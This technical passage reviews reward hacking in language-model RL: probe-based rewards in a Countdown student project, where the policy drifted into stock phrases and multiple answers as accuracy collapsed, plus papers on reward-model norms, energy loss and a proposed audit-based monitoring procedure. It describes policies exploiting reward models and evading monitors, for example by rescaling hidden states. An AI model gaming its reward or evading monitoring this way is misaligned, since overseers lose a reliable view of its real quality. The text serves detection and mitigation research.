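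This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it has gaps. The table compares run B with the verifier-trained policy, but run B started from the fine-tuned model, which may already have used these phrases more often. A direct test would be to add the phrases to an answer or delete them, then recompute the score. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting a probe on solutions rewritten in a neutral style, but did not try it. They also say that run A's policy learned to ramble by giving many answers. The extra answers can't have earned any reward, because training cut off each response after its first answer.

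Some of the rise in the score may come from changes in the reader model rather than in the text. The project report calls the reader model frozen, but the training program reloaded it from the latest checkpoint each round, so changes in the policy's hidden states could enter the reward. The phrase counts show that the text changed, but not how much of the rise this explains.

The claim that training made the probe's direction "causal" is weaker still. The researchers added a vector in that direction to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, and subtracted the accuracy with a random vector from the accuracy with the probe's vector. At three strengths, the differences were −0.072, +0.021 and −0.031 before training on the probe, and +0.041, +0.083 and −0.052 after run A. With 97 test cases, 0.083 is about 1.4 standard errors, and it is the largest of three results. Most of that difference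 comes from the random vector, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 17.0%, while the probe's vector raised it only to 25.3%.

The collapse is too large to be noise in the test, and it happened from both starting points. But the evidence comes from a student project with one small model, one task and one run per starting point. The researchers did not repeat the reward experiment on the larger model or run a random-reward control.

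Larger reward models have similar weaknesses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong ones and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, and a preference for the style of particular models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept apologising until training collapsed.

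### Keeping the verifier in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried two of the milder roles for a score, a product and a filter. The product multiplied the verifier's reward by the probe's probability. The filter sampled eight answers per problem and trained on the four that the probe scored highest, using only the verifier's rewards. Both runs started from the fine-tuned model and lasted 100 steps. The table gives results for 8,000 responses to 500 problems.

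| Training | First answer correct | Answers per response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 1.83 |
| Verifier × probe | 61.1% | 2.32 |
| Verifier, with the probe as filter | 59.8% | 0.91 |

Neither variant collapsed, which is the useful result, but the accuracy gains may be due to chance. The 2.8-point gain has a p-value of about 0.18 with one response per problem, which avoids counting similar responses as separate evidence.

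Multiplying the probe score by the verifier's score has a small flaw, because partial credit lets some wrong answers earn more than right ones. A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 earns 0.099, while a right answer with a probe score of 0.05 earns 0.05. A verifier that gives wrong answers zero would fix this.

Yeung and Ramaswamy interpret the lower number of answers under the filter as a habit of committing early to a correct answer. But an average of 0.91 answers per response means that at least 9% of responses contained no answer. They also recommend using the probe as a baseline but did not test this. POISE, described earlier, is the tested example.

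### Norms inside trained reward models

A standard reward model has the same form as a linear probe. Leaving out the constant, its reward is

r = w·h = ‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the weights w and the hidden state h. A longer hidden state therefore amplifies the score. Suppose ‖w‖ is 1. Answer A has norm 100 and a cosine of 0.020, which gives a reward of 2.0. Answer B has a lower cosine of 0.018, but its norm of 120 gives it 2.16, so B wins. If the cosine is negative, a larger norm lowers the reward.

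Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, argue that the spread of hidden-state norms is the main source of over-optimisation in reward models. They use "over-optimisation" to mean a kind of overfitting that can happen before any policy trains on the reward, where accuracy rises on the training data but stalls or falls on new prompts or on answers from new models.

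Their argument starts from the training loss, which falls as the preferred answer's reward moves further above the rejected one's. That difference is

r₁ − r₂ = ‖w‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖ × cos ψ′,

where ψ′ is the angle between w and h₁ − h₂. In their experiments ‖w‖ stayed close to 1, so training had to increase the distance between the two hidden states or align their difference with w. The distance did grow, and it grew more for some pairs than for others.

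However, two hidden states can be far apart and still have the same norm. In the published plots, the norms run from about 174 to 186 for a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B, and from 90.8 to 92.8 for one built on Llama-3.2-3B. If the direction is held fixed, these differences change the reward by at most 7% for the Qwen model and 2% for the Llama model. The distances reach tens of units, and two vectors of length 92 that are 40 apart differ in direction by 25 degrees, so the growth in distance must come almost entirely from changes in direction. If these models read h after the final normalisation, as standard ones do, the norm can change only when the direction does.

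The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (average reward in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues say that penalizing the squared average of a batch's rewards restrains extreme rewards, and they give a gradient proportional to each answer's own reward. That gradient doesn't follow from the formula, because the derivative of the squared average is the same for every reward in the batch. The penalty as written only keeps the average near zero. For example, it penalizes rewards of 1 and 3 but not rewards of 10 and −10, which average zero.

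It still seems to help a little. Hong and colleagues trained reward models on labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, and measured how well their rankings of four answers agreed with ArmoRM's. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. "New writers" are language models whose answers were not in the training data.

| Base model | New prompts: standard | New prompts: with penalty | New prompts and writers: standard | New prompts and writers: with penalty |
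|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard model's performance drops by 0.118 on text from new writers, and the penalty recovers 0.024 of that. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy that changes during training gradually becomes a new writer.

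Hong and colleagues also tried dividing the difference between two rewards by their combined size, √(r₁² + r₂²). The resulting loss did worse than the standard one in every test, and they conclude that a reward model needs the norm. But the division removes the overall scale of the rewards, whatever its source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score from ArmoRM stagnated in the second half of training with the standard reward model but kept rising with the penalised one. In a larger comparison with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, from 8.4% to 9.0% and cut the average answer length from 2,180 to 1,337. The standard model there was a published checkpoint, so other differences in training may have contributed. On RM-Bench, a test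 of reward models, the penalised model did better on hard pairs (52.1% against 47.8%), worse on easy ones (85.0% against 88.4%) and equally well overall. The penalty may well be worth using, but these results don't establish that norm spread causes over-optimisation.

*When Distance Distracts* (2025) gives the distance between hidden states a different role. The gradient on w has the size

σ(r₂ − r₁) × ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

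which is the model's error on the pair times the distance. If the model misjudges two pairs equally, but one pair lies 20 apart and the other 4, the first gets an update five times as large. Pairs that differ only subtly therefore teach the model less. The proposed fix, NormBT, reweights the pairs to correct for this. Normalising the hidden state before the reward layer made training more stable but left the relative weighting of pairs unsolved.

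One advantage of reading a hidden state over scoring with token probabilities is that the score depends less on exact wording. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that put a linear layer on the hidden state with "implicit" ones, which use the log-probability that a trained model gives the answer relative to a reference model. The implicit ones relied more on the exact tokens and did worse on paraphrased or translated answers. A linear read-out can still learn stock phrases, though.

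### Regularising hidden states by keeping the language model

An earlier remedy acts on the hidden states without measuring their norms. A new reward layer starts with random weights, and training on it can distort hidden states that were useful for many other purposes. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the original output matrix alongside the reward layer and trained both:

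loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the simplest and most stable version, the second term rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability. The hidden states must then remain good enough for writing text. These are the accuracies on preference pairs for Gemma-2B-it, trained on 40,000 pairs:

| Reward model | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
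| Frozen hidden states, new nonlinear layer | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Standard | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The method in the first row is close to a probe, and it did worst on all three tests. The hidden states of an ordinary language model may therefore be better suited to judging whether a sum is right than to judging general preferences.

Yang and colleagues then optimised against these reward models and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. Under best-of-N with up to 405 answers, the gold score of answers chosen by some standard reward models levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, which corresponds to N of about 150. Under reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score began to fall early in training while the reward being optimised kept rising. With the text-generation loss, both scores rose. As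 on Countdown, a score that worked for choosing answers failed sooner as a training reward.

### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

Norms may also reveal over-optimisation in the policy itself. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured how a hidden state's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, changes across the last layer:

energy loss = ‖h going in‖₁ − ‖h coming out‖₁,

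averaged over the answer's tokens. If (3, −1, 2) goes in and (2, −1, 1) comes out, the energy loss is 6 − 4 = 2.

In the models studied, the energy loss rose during PPO training, mainly because the output norm fell. It rose most in answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking, meaning they exploited the reward model through habits such as repetition or excessive caution. People agreed with more than 95% of these labels. Answers with a very large energy loss also depended less on their prompts, as measured by comparing how predictable an answer was with and without its context.

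The definition doesn't specify whether the outgoing vector is taken before or after the final normalisation, which affects how to interpret a change in its L1 norm. After normalisation with a gain of 1, the L2 norm is constant, but the L1 norm still depends on how evenly the magnitude is spread across the entries. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 2 and 4. A falling L1 norm could then mean that the hidden state had become concentrated in fewer entries, not that it had shrunk.

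The paper's theory doesn't explain the effect. It bounds the mutual information between prompt and answer, a measure of how much the answer depends on the prompt, by

average of (energy loss + α)² / 2σ² + a constant,

where α is the average norm coming out minus the average norm going in. But α is just minus the average energy loss, so the first term is the variance of the energy loss across prompts. If every prompt's energy loss rose by 10, the bound would stay the same. For a single prompt, more energy loss lowers the bound only while it is below average, and the hacking answers are the ones with unusually high values. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the effect above the threshold is an open question. They also prove a bound based on the outgoing norm alone, which fits their observations better, although a lower ceiling doesn't force the quantity beneath it to fall.

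A simpler explanation is that the policy became more certain. Late-layer norms and output entropy tend to rise and fall together, as described earlier, so a drop in entropy during training could appear as energy loss. Output entropy is therefore the first baseline energy loss should beat as a warning signal.

Miao and colleagues also used the signal in training. Their method, EPPO, changes the reward to

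r − η × |energy loss of the starting model − energy loss of the policy|,

where η sets the strength of the penalty. With Llama3-8B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers to those from PPO with a KL penalty in 51% of comparisons, preferred the latter in 20% and called the rest ties. Against InfoRM, a more robust reward model, EPPO won 39% and lost 25%. These are useful gains, but the penalty reads the live policy. If the outgoing vector comes from before the final normalisation, the policy could reduce the penalty by rescaling its hidden states, without writing anything differently. Energy loss would then stop working as an independent alarm.

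### A monitoring procedure

The verifier in the Countdown runs recorded the failure as it happened. Where no program can grade every rollout, regular audits can take the verifier's place. In each audit, the most trusted grader available labels a few hundred new rollouts, and these labels are not used in the reward. Eight answers to each of 50 prompts would give 400 labels and allow comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Such labels can be cheap, as they were for the rubric probe.

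| Quantity to log | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Average score minus audited quality, compared with its value at the start | The gap widens |
| Within-question AUROC on audited answers | It falls towards 0.5 |
| Spread of scores within a group | Scores crowd together near the maximum |
| Current reader's scores for a stored set of old answers | Scores change although the text has not |
| Length, phrases and formatting, and their correlation with the score | A feature spreads to most rollouts or tracks the score closely |
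| Hidden-state norm, energy loss and output entropy | A sharp move away from the starting values |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | No fixed limit, but a sudden rise calls for an audit |

The features in the fifth row need both measurements, frequency and correlation with the score. A correlation can expose a preference early. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.488 between length and the score of a standard reward model, which its method reduced to 0.123. But once every rollout has a feature, the feature's correlation with the score disappears. By the end of run B, all responses contained at least three kinds of stock phrase, so only the phrases' frequency would have revealed the problem. A program can find such phrases without a list by comparing word frequencies in new high-scoring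 answers with those in stored ones.

The gap is the most direct signal. A simple rule is to pause and examine the rollouts when it has widened by 0.1, and to stop when it has widened by 0.2. With 400 labels, a change in accuracy between two audits has a standard error of about 0.035, or more if answers to the same prompt are similar, so a change of 0.1 is unlikely to be noise. Applied to the Countdown runs, the rule gives:

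| Step | Run A: gap widened by | Run A: verifier | Run B: gap widened by | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 (just below the limit) | 0.582 | 0.50 (stop) | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.15 (pause) | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.28 (stop) | 0.528 | 0.57 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.385 | 0.61 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.79 | 0.321 | 0.65 | 0.166 |

Run A would have stopped at step 40, with most of its accuracy intact. A rule that waited for the verifier's average to fall by 0.1 would have acted only at step 60. In run B, the damage happened within 20 steps, so even the first check after the start would have been too late. Scheduling audits by the movement of the score is therefore better than scheduling them by the number of steps. The probe's average rose by 0.39 in those 20 steps, so an audit after every rise of 0.05 would have allowed about seven checks. These limits were chosen knowing how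 the runs ended, and another task would need its own.

A limit on KL would not have worked as well, because a limit of 0.2 would have stopped run A in time but run B too late. Run A had lost 0.04 of its verifier reward at a KL of 0.23, while run B had already lost 0.11 at a KL of 0.15.

Scores crowded near the maximum are a late sign that training has broken the score. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.99, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.10. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink as scores crowd together. Run B's policy still drifted, and its KL nearly doubled after step 40, from 0.28 to 0.54. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, would also magnify the small differences that remain.

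After training stops, the next step is to work out how much of the rise in the score comes from the text and how much from the reader, as in the earlier example with norms. To do this, score some old and new answers with the original copy of the reader. The difference between those scores is the part that comes from the text, and the rest of the rise comes from the reader. If most of it comes from the reader, training can go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a truly frozen copy, provided that this copy still ranks new answers to the same question well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that the hidden states for the same answer differed significantly between training steps, so this check is worth running even when the text looks normal.

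If the text accounts for most of the rise and the within-question AUROC has dropped, the probe needs refitting. The new training data should include wrong answers that scored highly, since the old data had too few of them. Refitting works best early, while there are still enough right answers to label. If all wrong answers were readable, about 48% of run A's answers were still right at step 40, so 400 labels would include about 190 right answers. At the end of run B, 400 labels would include 29. After refitting, training should resume from the last checkpoint before the warning, because the later policy has already learned the exploit.

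However, in experiments by Fel and colleagues, training with probes that were refitted continuously left the policy harder to monitor than training with a fixed direction did. If a refitted probe fails in the same way, or no longer beats a classifier based on length and phrases, the score should no longer be part of the reward. It may still be useful for choosing among answers from a policy that was not trained on it.

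The checkpoint to keep should be the one with the highest audited quality, regardless of its score. In both Countdown runs, that would have been the starting policy or a checkpoint barely distinguishable from it.
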